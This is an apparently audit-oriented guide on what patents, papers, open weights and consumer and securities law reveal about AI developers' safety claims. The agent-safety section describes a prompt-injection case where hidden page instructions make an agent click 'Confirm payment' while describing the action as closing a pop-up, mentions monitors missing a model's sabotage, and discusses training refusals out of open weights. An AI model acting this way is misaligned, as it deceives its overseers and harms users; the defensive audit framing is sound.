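Developers write system cards and risk reports largely for readers who worry about safety, but they apply for patents for commercial reasons. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually until 20 years after filing. In return, the applicant has to explain the invention to the public. A patent may therefore contain technical details that a system card leaves out, such as the steps a safeguard follows before it blocks something. It also names the inventors and gives a date by which they had worked out the idea.

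### What the applicant has to explain

A patent's claims can be much narrower than the description in its specification, as they are in US patent 12,437,238, which Anthropic owns. *Generation of agentic trajectories for training artificial intelligence agents* (Zarkesh, Lukyantseva et al., 2025), as the patent is titled, describes a way to collect training data for agents that operate software. A program between a person and an application intercepts each click or keystroke, saves the state of the screen before the action, translates the action into a command that a machine can carry out, and adds the screen state and the command to a training dataset.

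The summary in the specification covers any system that does these four things. Claim 1 is narrower because it requires a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to do the translation and part of the software to run on the user's own device. The patent examiner sent the applicant 27 pages of comments in December 2024, so the applicant may have added these requirements to win approval. An auditor should not assume that these conditions describe a real product.

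The specification also contains numbered "clauses" that look like claims but do not add to what this patent protects. Some describe a way of feeding images to a model, which Hawthorne, Kirazci and colleagues (2026) claim separately in US patent 12,619,815.

Under section 112 of the US patent statute (35 U.S.C. 112), a patent's specification must enable a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention, a requirement called enablement. Article 83 of the European Patent Convention similarly requires a disclosure clear and complete enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention. Neither rule requires the company to use the invention or show that it works better than the alternatives. Section 112 also requires inventors to disclose the best way they know of carrying out the invention, but since 2011 US courts have been unable to invalidate a patent for an inventor's failure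 to do so.

US law lets applicants describe experiments that nobody has run, as long as they do not present them as completed work. The patent office asks applicants to use the past tense only for real results. "The classifier blocked 99% of requests" should therefore describe a real result, but the same sentence with "blocks" may be a prediction.

The inventors' names are probably the most reliable facts in a US patent. Each inventor normally signs a declaration of inventorship, which carries penalties for wilful falsehood, and an error in the list of inventors can put the patent at risk. The declaration does not cover every technical statement in the specification.

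### When an application becomes public

Patent offices publish most applications about 18 months after the priority date, which is the earliest filing date an application relies on. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, outsiders could read few of the applications that OpenAI had first filed after March 2025. An auditor who searches patents will therefore find very little about the latest safeguards in a newly released model.

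An applicant in the United States can ask the patent office not to publish its application if it certifies that it has not filed and will not file for the same invention in another country that publishes applications at 18 months. The public then sees the application only if the office grants the patent. An abandoned application can stay secret indefinitely.

The code after a patent number indicates whether the patent office published the application before granting the patent. According to *OpenAI Patent List*, a web page by the software company Originality.ai, A1 marks a published application that is still pending, B2 a granted patent whose application was published earlier, and B1 a granted patent whose application was not. A B1 code does not prove that the applicant asked for secrecy, because some patents are granted quickly. Anthropic's US 12,387,036 B1 took just under 17 months from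 priority date to grant, according to the dates in PatentVest's commercial analysis *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026).

Once a patent application is published, anyone can read the correspondence between the applicant and the examiner. Applicants use it to argue that their method differs from earlier ones, and they sometimes submit supporting test data. An auditor who finds a promising patent should also read this correspondence, since the company will find it awkward to contradict what it told the examiner about its safeguard.

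### Undisclosed training data

A skilled reader may be unable to reproduce a neural network from its description without the training data or the weights. A board of appeal at the European Patent Office (EPO) dealt with this problem in 2020 in decision T 161/18. The applicant wanted to use a blood-pressure curve measured away from the heart to calculate how much blood the heart pumps, and used a neural network to convert the curve into the pressure in the aorta. The applicant stated only that the training data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health, and did not identify any suitable dataset.

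The board held that a skilled person could not carry out the training, so the application failed under Article 83. It also held that a network could not supply the inventive step a patent needs if the applicant had not disclosed the network's training in detail.

The decision does not oblige applicants to publish their data. Since 2024, the EPO's guidelines have called for a description of the training dataset's characteristics only if the invention's technical effect depends on them and a skilled person could not work them out. Applicants generally do not have to provide the dataset itself. US examiners ask whether a skilled person could make the invention without undue experimentation, and no special rule covers training data. In either system, a paragraph on the type of data will often be enough, but an auditor can't use it to test the dataset for gaps or contamination.

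OpenAI has also made few filings that the European rule could affect. GreyB's *OpenAI Patents*, another commercial analysis, counts 115 of the company's patents and applications in the United States and two at the EPO.

Patent disclosure rules are stronger in biology, where an inventor who cannot adequately describe a micro-organism in words deposits a sample with a recognised collection under the Budapest Treaty of 1977. In a 2020 issues paper, the World Intellectual Property Organization asked whether a similar system for algorithms would be useful, and whether applicants should have to disclose or describe their training data.

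A deposited model would be much better evidence than a description, because an auditor could run it. Until a patent is granted, European rules on micro-organisms let the applicant limit access to an independent expert, whose position is similar to that of an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. But the collection of model weights would be a target for theft, and training data may contain personal or copyrighted material. The deposited version would also date from filing, perhaps years before the one customers use. If deposits were required, AI companies would probably file fewer patents.

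### What OpenAI and Anthropic own

In July 2026, PatentVest counted 69 patent families in OpenAI's name. A family normally groups all the filings for one invention, but OpenAI often files the same invention in several forms. PatentVest estimates that the 69 families cover 34 to 36 distinct inventions. OpenAI filed 49 of the families itself, none before mid-2022. It acquired 16 with Rain Neuromorphics, a chip company, and four with Rockset, a database company.

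Other vendors report different totals. GreyB gives 140 patents in 75 families near the top of its page and 110 in 58 families near the bottom. Lumenci's *OpenAI Patent Portfolio Analysis* gives 58 patents in 38 families up to September 2025, only one of them acquired. But Lumenci's list of OpenAI's most cited patents includes two that PatentVest attributes to Rockset, so its count of acquired patents is almost certainly too low.

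Lists based on current ownership can mislead in a similar way. IPqwery's *Openai Opco, LLC*, which lists patents and trademarks in the company's name, dates OpenAI's first patent to 2018. A reader who didn't separate out the acquired patents would conclude that OpenAI was patenting hardware four years before it filed anything of its own. An auditor who needs an exact count has to check each patent's ownership.

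Most of the 49 families cover features of OpenAI's products, such as the Canvas editing window, the Sora video generator and agents that click through software. PatentVest's list also includes patents on model architecture and pre-training. They cover the design of Sora's video model, Whisper, a speech model trained on about 680,000 hours of audio, and a pre-training method for embeddings, the lists of numbers that let a search engine compare meanings. PatentVest nevertheless says that none of the families covers a model's architecture, pre-training or alignment. That claim would be more accurate if it referred only to the architecture and pre-training of the main GPT models.

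The part about alignment is out of date. A September 2026 copy of IPqwery's listing includes an application called "Deliberative alignment of language models to comply with policies". *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of the same name, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI states in *Deliberative alignment* (2024) that it used the method on its o-series models. The listing also includes an application on a security architecture for training agents. Both applications may have become public after PatentVest finished its count.

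Anthropic owns about 17 patent families, and PatentVest believes Anthropic acquired all but one. The exception, US 12,387,036, describes an agent that operates software, and it too probably began at another company. The oldest families came from IBM and have priority dates from 2016 onwards, before Anthropic existed.

Both portfolios are tiny compared with those of the large technology companies. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* reports figures from the data company IFI Claims on US AI patent applications in 2025.

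| Company | US applications, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 |
| Google | 671 |
| Microsoft | 585 |
| OpenAI | 27 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| xAI, DeepSeek | None |

Most applications first filed in 2025 were still confidential at the end of that year, so these figures probably refer to applications published in 2025. Google's total is about 25 times OpenAI's, but Google also makes phones, chips and many other products, and a larger portfolio does not indicate that its models are safer.

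Google's portfolio weakens PatentVest's conclusion that leading AI companies leave their science unpatented. It includes US patent 10,452,978 on the Transformer, the architecture that nearly every large developer now builds on. A patent's owner may therefore be only one of many companies that use the method.

### Patent, secret or paper

PatentVest attributes the gaps to OpenAI patenting what competitors can see and keeping the rest secret. OpenAI filed its Canvas patent three days before it launched the product and several Sora patents the day before it announced Sora. Millions of people were about to see how these features behaved, so OpenAI could no longer keep that behavior secret. If a competitor copied the features, OpenAI could find evidence of it in the competitor's product.

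A competitor that copied a training method from a patent would use it on its own servers, where OpenAI could hardly detect it. The patent would have disclosed the method to competitors and given OpenAI little chance to enforce its rights. A trade secret has no fixed expiry date, but it does not protect against a competitor who discovers the same method independently.

Companies can also publish their research. PARAT, a tracker of corporate AI activity run by a group at Georgetown University, counts 166 AI research articles by OpenAI between 2015 and 2025, including 20 on AI safety. Publishing a method generally prevents anyone else from patenting it later. US law gives inventors a year to file after they publish their own work, so PatentVest is not quite right that publishing permanently prevents OpenAI from patenting it too. Europe has no such general grace period, so a company that publishes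 first will often have a US patent and no European one.

Patents give auditors the most information about the parts of a system that users can already see, and little about training data, tests for dangerous capabilities, internal use or the security of the weights. A missing patent is poor evidence that a safeguard does not exist, since the company may have kept the safeguard secret, published it instead of patenting it, or filed an application in the last 18 months that is not yet public.

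Relevant patents can be hard to find. In many of its patent applications, OpenAI calls its model a "generative response engine" and never mentions ChatGPT, so searching by owner or inventor works better than searching by product name.

### A moderation classifier in a patent and a paper

OpenAI's application US 2024/0362421 covers a classifier that flags sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content. The company had already described its system for this task in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The paper explains how the researchers defined the categories, wrote instructions for labellers, controlled data quality and found rare examples through active learning, in which the model helps choose what people label next. They also used several methods to prevent overfitting, where a model learns accidents of its training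 data instead of the general pattern.

PatentVest's summary of the application covers much of the same material but is more specific on two points. OpenAI describes a loop that repeatedly cleans the training data and retrains the model until the results stabilise. It also describes a check for a model that gives too much weight to one loaded word and so might flag "how do I kill a frozen program?" because of "kill".

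An auditor could ask which measure has to stabilise and on which data. If the company measures success against its own labels, the loop may settle on the labellers' mistakes, for instance by removing correct examples that conflict with the model's output. The auditor could also ask for a list of the words that caused trouble, with each word's error rate before and after the correction. The auditor would still need to read the patent claims, because PatentVest worked mainly from the specifications.

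The paper is still better evidence than the patent of how well the classifier works. In *New and improved content moderation tooling*, OpenAI refers readers to the paper for the training process and performance, and releases a labelled dataset for testing. Developers can send text to OpenAI's moderation service, so an auditor could run these examples through the current classifier and compare its outputs with the labels. The auditor would need to treat a good score with some caution, because later versions may have been trained on these examples, which have been public for years.

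Neither the paper nor the application shows that OpenAI still uses the method. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*, which covers a later model, is better evidence of continued use. In it, OpenAI says it builds the dataset in a continuous loop of real-world data, active learning, expert labelling and synthetic examples, and refers readers to the 2022 paper for details. This is still the company's own claim, but it connects the published method to a product.

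The dates also need checking. The paper appeared in August 2022, but the web page for OpenAI's *A holistic approach to undesired content detection in the real world* (2024) is dated 20 June 2024. The patent office published the application in 2024, so OpenAI probably first filed it between mid-2022 and mid-2023. Someone who dated the paper from the web page would conclude that OpenAI had filed long before publishing the paper.

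### A safety check on an agent's clicks

Application US 2025/0348183 describes an agent that operates ordinary programs through an almost invisible window on top of them. According to PatentVest, the system takes a screenshot, sends it to a model, receives an instruction such as "click here", and passes the click to the program underneath. Before the agent acts, a safety layer checks the model's written description of the next action and blocks the action if it looks dangerous. A smaller model also checks whether the click will land on the intended button and corrects the aim. Two related applications add details, including snapshots taken before and after each action that OpenAI can use for training.

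PatentVest links these applications to Operator, OpenAI's computer-using agent, based on their content. An auditor would first ask whether Operator or any later product has this safety layer, and since which version. If one does, the auditor can use the design to ask more specific questions.

| Feature in the applications | Question for OpenAI | Test or record |
|---|---|---|
| The safety layer reads the model's description of its next action | Does it also examine the screen and the click itself? | Harmful clicks paired with harmless descriptions |
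| A second model can move the click | Does the safety layer check the action again afterwards? | Time-stamped logs of both checks |
| The agent can act through the screen, a web page's code or a program's own commands | Does the same check cover all three? | One harmful task attempted by each route |
| The hidden window stays in control while the program runs behind it | How can the user see and stop an action? | Time from the stop command to the last click |
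| The system saves snapshots for training | Did users agree to this, and who can see the images? | Consent records and a sample of snapshots |

The first question matters most. Suppose hidden instructions on a web page lead the agent to click "Confirm payment", while the agent describes its action as "closing the pop-up". A safety layer that reads only the description will let the payment through. OpenAI's monitors sometimes missed Astra's sabotage, so an auditor shouldn't accept an agent's account of its own actions without checking it. The auditor could prepare several hundred different mismatches like this and count how many the layer blocks.

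The auditor should also ask how often the layer blocks harmless actions. If it wrongly blocked one in 1,000, a job of 200 clicks would have an 18% chance of being interrupted at least once (1 − 0.999^200). The people responsible for the product would then have a reason to make the layer less strict. The auditor could check whether they had done so from a history of the layer's settings that names who approved each change.

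The application is good evidence of what OpenAI knew, even if the company never built the layer. By the filing date, its staff had recognised that an agent controlling a real computer might do something dangerous, and had thought of a way to reduce the risk.

According to PatentVest's summary of application US 2026/0073295, a model generates private reasoning, uses it to answer, and then discards it, while a cheaper model writes the summary that users see. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on this reasoning, so an auditor should ask whether the system only removes it from the model's working memory or also deletes it from the company's logs.

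### From a described method to a used one

A company can patent a method it never uses. PatentVest found no OpenAI product that matched a patent application on personal assistants that negotiate with one another. Applicants also describe as many alternatives as they can, because broad descriptions can support broad claims. Zarkesh and colleagues list eight types of training data, including videos of people using software, PDF documents and images of web pages, and write that the agent's training may include "one or more" of them. That allows 255 combinations, and a reader can't tell from the patent which of them, if any, a company chose.

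The patents rarely include measurements. PatentVest often found promises of greater efficiency without test results to support them, and considers the Whisper patent the only thoroughly evidenced one. An unusual exception is OpenAI's patent on reusing a model's work on repeated text. It claims an automatic 50% discount for customers, which anyone can compare with the company's price list.

Product markings and deployed code are better evidence than the patent itself that a company uses an invention. US law encourages companies to mark products with their patent numbers, or to list products and patents together on a web page, because otherwise they may lose damages for infringement that occurred before they gave notice. A company that does either is asserting that the patent covers the product, and the law penalises false marking intended to deceive. If the company has done neither, an auditor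 can ask for the code and the date it went into service.

### Who invented Anthropic's training method

A patent's ownership can mislead even a careful reader. The May 2026 post *How Anthropic Trained Computer Use* treats US 12,437,238 as an account of how Anthropic trained Claude to operate a computer. The dates seem consistent with that reading, since the applicant filed on 7 October 2024 and Anthropic announced Computer Use later that month.

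The post describes a system with three stages. The system first records people's actions, along with optional notes on why they took them. A model then infers the intention behind each action. Finally, a stronger model turns each real example into dozens of variations. The patent's 20 claims cover the recording, the notes and the translation of actions into commands, but none requires the final stage. Competitors therefore could not avoid the patent by leaving that stage out, contrary to what the post suggests.

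The post's larger mistake is about who invented the method. The patent relies on eight provisional applications (placeholders that secure an early filing date), all filed in March and April 2024. Five have "Adept" in the title, including "Adept Recorder". Adept was a start-up that built agents to operate software. The patent's background section calls Adept "an ML research and product lab", and a first-person passage mentions "my cofounders". The nine inventors include Adept co-founder David Luan, as well as Rohan Bavishi, Erich Elsen and Curtis Hawthorne, who wrote technical announcements for Adept that the patent cites.

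The related patent by Hawthorne and colleagues fits the same pattern. Anthropic owns it, but seven of its twelve inventors wrote those Adept announcements.

The inventors, titles and dates leave little doubt that the method came from Adept and that Anthropic acquired the rights. An auditor can look up the date of the transfer and the parties to it in the US patent office's public register of assignments, the documents that transfer ownership. If Anthropic acquired the rights after October 2024, the patent is very weak evidence of how it trained the first version of Computer Use. Even an earlier acquisition would show only that Anthropic could have used the method.

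US 12,387,036, the patent that PatentVest considers Anthropic's own, probably also came from Adept. Its priority date is 20 March 2024, the day the applicant filed five of the eight provisional applications. *The Secret Behind Anthropic's Agentic AI Patent (Claude + Adept + Amazon)*, a podcast episode from The Best Practice, also traces the patent to Adept. It highlights an unusual technique that Zarkesh and colleagues also describe, placing a "newline character" between rows of image patches. If this patent did come from Adept, none of the 17 families that PatentVest counted began at Anthropic.

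Anthropic may have bought the patents to use the methods, or only to keep others from suing it over them. An auditor could ask whether it also received Adept's code or recordings of people at work. If Anthropic trained a model on those recordings, the auditor would need to know what they contained and whether the people in them had agreed.

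## Research papers, technical reports and open weights

Research papers and technical reports often contain measurements, which are rare in patents. An auditor can sometimes use these numbers to work out something the developer never stated. If the developer has also released the model's weights, the auditor can run the model and repeat the reported tests without the developer's help.

### Estimating training compute

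The most useful of these calculations estimates how many arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold for a "frontier model" is 10^26. A developer that crosses either threshold takes on extra legal duties.

The standard estimate is:

C = 6ND

*C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (weights) the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it processes in training. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of about six.

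Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so that model is a good check on the formula. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta reported the same total. The model was therefore almost four times over the EU's threshold but well below California's.

It is harder to tell whether training Mistral Large 4 took 10^25 operations. The French company Mistral announced the model on 6 October 2026 and gave its size as 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. The model is a mixture of experts, so it has many blocks of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token. With *N* at 49 billion, training would reach 10^25 operations at about 34 trillion tokens. Mistral (2026), the company's later documentation, gives 52 billion active parameters, which lowers the figure to about 32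 trillion. An auditor who mistakenly used the total number of parameters would get only 1.6 trillion tokens.

Mistral does not appear to have published the number of training tokens. The documentation, dated 5 November, lists the parameters and prices but no token count. In the announcement, Mistral mentions that much of the data was multilingual, covering more than 160 languages, but this doesn't reveal the total. If Mistral used as many tokens as Meta did for Llama 3.1, its model would be at about half the EU threshold. If it used the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models in 2025, it would be slightly above.

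### A second estimate from the hardware

An auditor who lacks the token count can start from the number of chips. Mistral says it trained its Large 4 model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. *Mistral AI publie les poids ouverts de son modèle « Large 4 »* (2026) reports that training took two months and drew about 10 megawatts. That is about 2.6 kilowatts per chip, which is plausible once cooling and other equipment are included, so the reported chip count is believable.

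Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 3,800 chips running at full speed for 60 days would perform about 4.9 × 10^25 operations. No training run achieves full speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The share of full speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation. The table shows the total number of operations at different levels of utilisation, and the number of tokens each total would imply with 52 billion active parameters.

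| Utilisation | Operations | Implied training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.7 × 10^25 | 24 trillion |
| 20% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 32 trillion |
| 30% | 1.5 × 10^25 | 47 trillion |
| 40% | 2.0 × 10^25 | 63 trillion |

Meta reported utilisation of about 40% for Llama 3.1 405B. Mixture-of-experts models usually achieve less, but Mistral would have needed only a little over 20% to cross the EU threshold. On these figures the model is more likely above the threshold than below it.

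The estimate is still too rough to be conclusive. "Two months" may be a rounded figure, and some of the chips may have been idle or doing other work. Mistral may also have trained at 8-bit precision, which would double the chips' top speed. An auditor could resolve most of this uncertainty with the token count and the cluster's usage logs.

### What the formula leaves out

The usual token count covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, from 28% to 41%.

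In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task and learns from how well each one scores. Writing these attempts also takes computing power, even for those the developer discards. Both the EU and California count later training by the developer towards their thresholds. If Mistral had used all 3,800 chips for those three weeks, the chip time would have increased by about a third. The true increase is probably smaller because the public preview ran on the same infrastructure.

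The formula also omits the work of relating each token to the others in a text, which grows with the text's length. It leaves out abandoned training runs and any computing power used to generate synthetic training data. These omissions hardly matter for Llama 3.1 405B, which is far over the threshold, but they could determine whether a model as close to it as Mistral Large 4 falls above or below.

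Even an exact total of training operations would be a poor measure of ability. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The Mistral preview scored 38 on the firm's general index, while GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model with only 18 billion active parameters, scored 42. GLM-5.3-Flash would need about 93 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations, so the more capable model may well be the one below the threshold.

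### Repeating the tests

Mistral released the weights of Large 4 at the end of October. Anyone who downloads them can count the parameters, which should settle whether 49 or 52 billion are active. More importantly, an auditor can rerun the developer's tests on a fixed copy, as many times as needed for reliable statistics, and add tests the developer did not run. The developer cannot change the copy halfway through or see what the auditor is testing.

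With open weights, an auditor can train a model's refusals away and then measure the ability that remains. This is much harder with hosted models. On CyberGym-E2E, a test in which the model reproduces and repairs real software flaws, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 1%, according to Tom's Hardware. Both models had declined tasks. The Mistral preview scored 82%. Read as a measure of ability, Astra's score would suggest that it can hardly do cybersecurity work, although OpenAI rates it at the Critical level. The UK AI Security Institute needed a version with safeguards switched off to measure what Astra could do.

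An auditor can check safety claims in the same way. According to Lautier, *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests, the highest rate among the open models Mistral compared. An auditor could test the model on different requests, then measure how much extra training it takes to remove the refusals. The second result matters more for an open model because anyone who downloads the weights can also train it to stop refusing.

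Version numbers matter for open models too. Stanciuc writes that the extra training improved both coding and cyber defence, but the released model scored 79% on CyberGym-E2E, three points below the preview. The drop could be due to chance. An outsider can rerun the released model to see how much its score varies, but would also need the preview's weights to find out whether the model got worse.

Compressed copies cause a similar problem. Mistral's official 4-bit version takes up about 610 gigabytes and needs four data-centre GPUs. Other people have compressed the model to as little as 233 gigabytes, and Lautier notes that no one has published a measure of what the model loses. A regulator that tests one of the smaller copies to save money can't assume that the results apply to the official model.

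### What the weights do not reveal

Weights contain no readable list of the model's training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records that Mistral released the model's weights but no information about its pre-training or fine-tuning data. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* page lists training data collection for another open Mistral model as "Undisclosed". An auditor can test for a particular document by giving the model its beginning and checking whether the model continues it word for word. A long exact match is good evidence that the document was in the training data, but the absence of a match proves little, because models do not memorise most of the data they process.

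The download also lacks the hosted service's safeguards. Before releasing the weights, Mistral gave vetted partners and public authorities the same model with lighter moderation. Some of ordinary customers' protection therefore presumably came from the service around the model, and a test of the weights would not cover that protection.

An auditor also cannot learn from the weights how people use the model. According to Stanciuc, some customers use agents running on Large 4 to probe their own applications for ways to break in. The same agents could probe someone else's. When a customer runs the model on its own machines, the logs stay there, so even Mistral may not know how the customer uses it. Mistral also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, even if someone finds a dangerous flaw. An auditor can, however, use those copies to repeat a test years later.

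### Research before and after release

Research papers could fill some of these gaps if developers studied their products in use and published the results. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that developers seldom do. The team collected generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It reports a total of 9,439 papers and, with the help of a language model, classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. For most of the analysis, it divided the credit for each paper among the authors' institutions, which left the equivalent of 1,527 corporate and 3,578 academic papers.

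The team then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas of risk in deployed systems, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 67 corporate papers (4%) and 217 academic papers (6%) covered any of them. Eight corporate papers dealt with misinformation and six with behavioural problems such as sycophancy and persuasion. No paper from either group dealt with addiction to AI systems or relationships with them. Only four papers in the whole database covered moderation and filtering, the safeguards that a hosted service places around its model.

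Corporate safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues also used two language models to classify the papers on testing and evaluation, and the models classified only about 15–35% as dealing substantively with systems in use.

The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, including those on subjects such as model design, so it does not mean that 96% of their safety research ignores deployed products. The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than the universities did, 16% compared with 12%.

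The search was also fairly crude. The terms listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it could have missed a paper about patients or diagnosis. The team left out system cards, where companies report some of this work, and did not collect papers from Meta's website. The paper's breakdown of its sample adds up to 8,261, not 9,439. Fixing these problems probably wouldn't turn 4% into a large share, but an auditor shouldn't treat the gap between 4% and 6% as precise.

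Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and unequal access to data. A company has the logs that would reveal harm, but publishing them could invite lawsuits. Universities face less of this risk but can't see the logs, which may be why their share is hardly better. A company that does study use may cover only some of its customers. Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, covered users of the company's app but not businesses using the model through the API.

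An auditor can expect to find much more published evidence about how a model behaves in a laboratory than about what happens to the people who use it. To learn about effects on users, the auditor will usually have to ask for complaints, incident records and samples of logs.

### Published methods and released models

A company can publish a safety method without using it in any product. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, with 31 papers, concerned better ways to use human feedback in training. This field includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies already used to make chatbots more helpful and less offensive. It also includes debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person judges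 between them. Delaney and colleagues considered debate too undeveloped to help the systems then in use.

Deliberative alignment is OpenAI's method of training a model to reason about written safety rules. In its system card for o1, published in December 2024, OpenAI confirms that the model reasons about the company's safety policies through this method. The card is much better evidence of use than the research paper or patent application on the method, because it describes a particular model that OpenAI had released. An auditor would still need to ask which version of the rules OpenAI used and whether it had trained later models the same way.

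OpenAI does not claim in the o1 system card to have used debate, a safety method its researchers proposed in 2018. The omission does not prove that OpenAI never used it, but a reader who assumed that the company applied every safety method it published would probably have been wrong about o1.

Delaney and colleagues' count can also make a company's protections look weaker than they are, because it could not include unpublished work. A company may keep a safety technique private if the technique also makes models more capable, since competitors could use it. A small number of papers on a subject, like a small number of patents, is therefore poor evidence that protections are weak.

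An auditor cannot determine from open weights alone which training method a developer used, because different methods can produce similar behaviour. The auditor needs the training records for the released version. Even if those records show that the developer used the method described in a paper, the auditor should ask for test results from otherwise identical models trained with and without it, because a method that worked on the paper's small model may do little for the large model customers use.

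## Public statements as evidence in enforcement and securities law

A developer that publishes a method and never uses it usually faces no legal consequences. But if it makes a misleading claim about a product it sells, a consumer protection agency can take action and investors may be able to sue. Either can use the company's own document as evidence.

### The test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has used the same three-part test for deception since 1983. The company must have made a representation or omission, it must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

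In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The representation at issue was Workado's advertised claim that the tool was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that it was only 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance, because the underlying model had been built for academic writing. Buyers who relied on the 98% figure were therefore likely to be misled. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and accuracy is the main reason to buy a detector. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence.

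The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive or that anyone believed the claim. It also treats a factual claim as implying that the company had a reasonable basis for it when it made the claim. A developer that publishes a safety figure before running the test may therefore have deceived its customers even if the test later confirms the figure. An auditor should compare the date of the test with the date of publication.

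True statements can also mislead. The hypothetical 99% figure for a classifier would do so if customers took a laboratory result as a measure of performance on real traffic. The FTC judges the overall impression, so an explanation deep inside a system card may not make up for a misleading headline on the launch page.

A first violation of Section 5 rarely leads to a fine. The FTC usually obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each breach of the order.

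### Pieces Technologies' error rate

States have similar laws, and Texas used its own in September 2024 against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company. Pieces sold a generative AI product that summarised patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time. In its marketing, Pieces claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%.

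Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that Pieces's error figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. They settled without a fine or a trial, and the settlement contains no competing figure, so the case did not establish how often the product made severe errors.

An auditor could still have calculated how much evidence the claim needed. Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate was below one per 100,000. A doctor who spent two minutes on each would need 10,000 hours. A company could use software to choose which summaries a doctor reads, but the result would depend on how many errors the software missed and on who decided which errors were "severe".

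Under its five-year settlement, Pieces must either define any metric it advertises for its generative AI products and explain how it calculated the metric, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. It may not make unsubstantiated claims about its products' accuracy or testing. It must also tell hospitals what kinds of data and models it used in training, how to use the product, and which known or reasonably knowable limitations and misuses could harm patients.

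Hospitals gain the most from the requirement that Pieces describe its product's limitations. Pieces could avoid the rules on metrics by no longer advertising any, but it would still have to meet this requirement.

### Statements to investors

US securities law prohibits untrue statements of material fact and half-truths, which mislead because they omit a material fact. Under Rule 10b-5, the general antifraud rule, an investor who sues must prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the misstatement caused a loss. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. To decide whether an uncertain event is material, courts weigh both its probability and its magnitude.

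In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold software for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that its AI eliminated the need for human order-taking. The SEC found that the vast majority of orders needed human help, and that until September 2022 every unit Presto had installed ran on another company's speech technology. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's poor finances. An auditor could have tested the main claim by asking for the log of human interventions.

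Stricter rules apply to a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue over a material misstatement in it without proving that the company intended to mislead them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. Safety claims in a registration statement therefore usually get some checking by people who could lose money if the claims are wrong, but no such rule covers system cards.

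Developers often state their conclusions about safety as opinions, such as "we believe the risk is low". In its 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not a misstatement just because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. A company that wrote "we believe our model is safe" without mentioning that its own testers disagreed would take a considerable legal risk.

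### A company's own words in court

US courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts a party's own statement when an opposing party offers it. The statement need not have been against the company's interest when made, so favorable claims about a product also qualify. The rule also covers what employees say about matters within their jobs while they work for the company, which could include a safety researcher's post about a model.

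The exemption lets a regulator use a system card against the developer, but the developer can't rely on it to offer the same card as proof that its model was safe. If a quoted passage is misleading out of context, the developer can ask the court to consider the rest of the document. An outside tester's report falls under the exemption only if the developer adopted the findings as its own.

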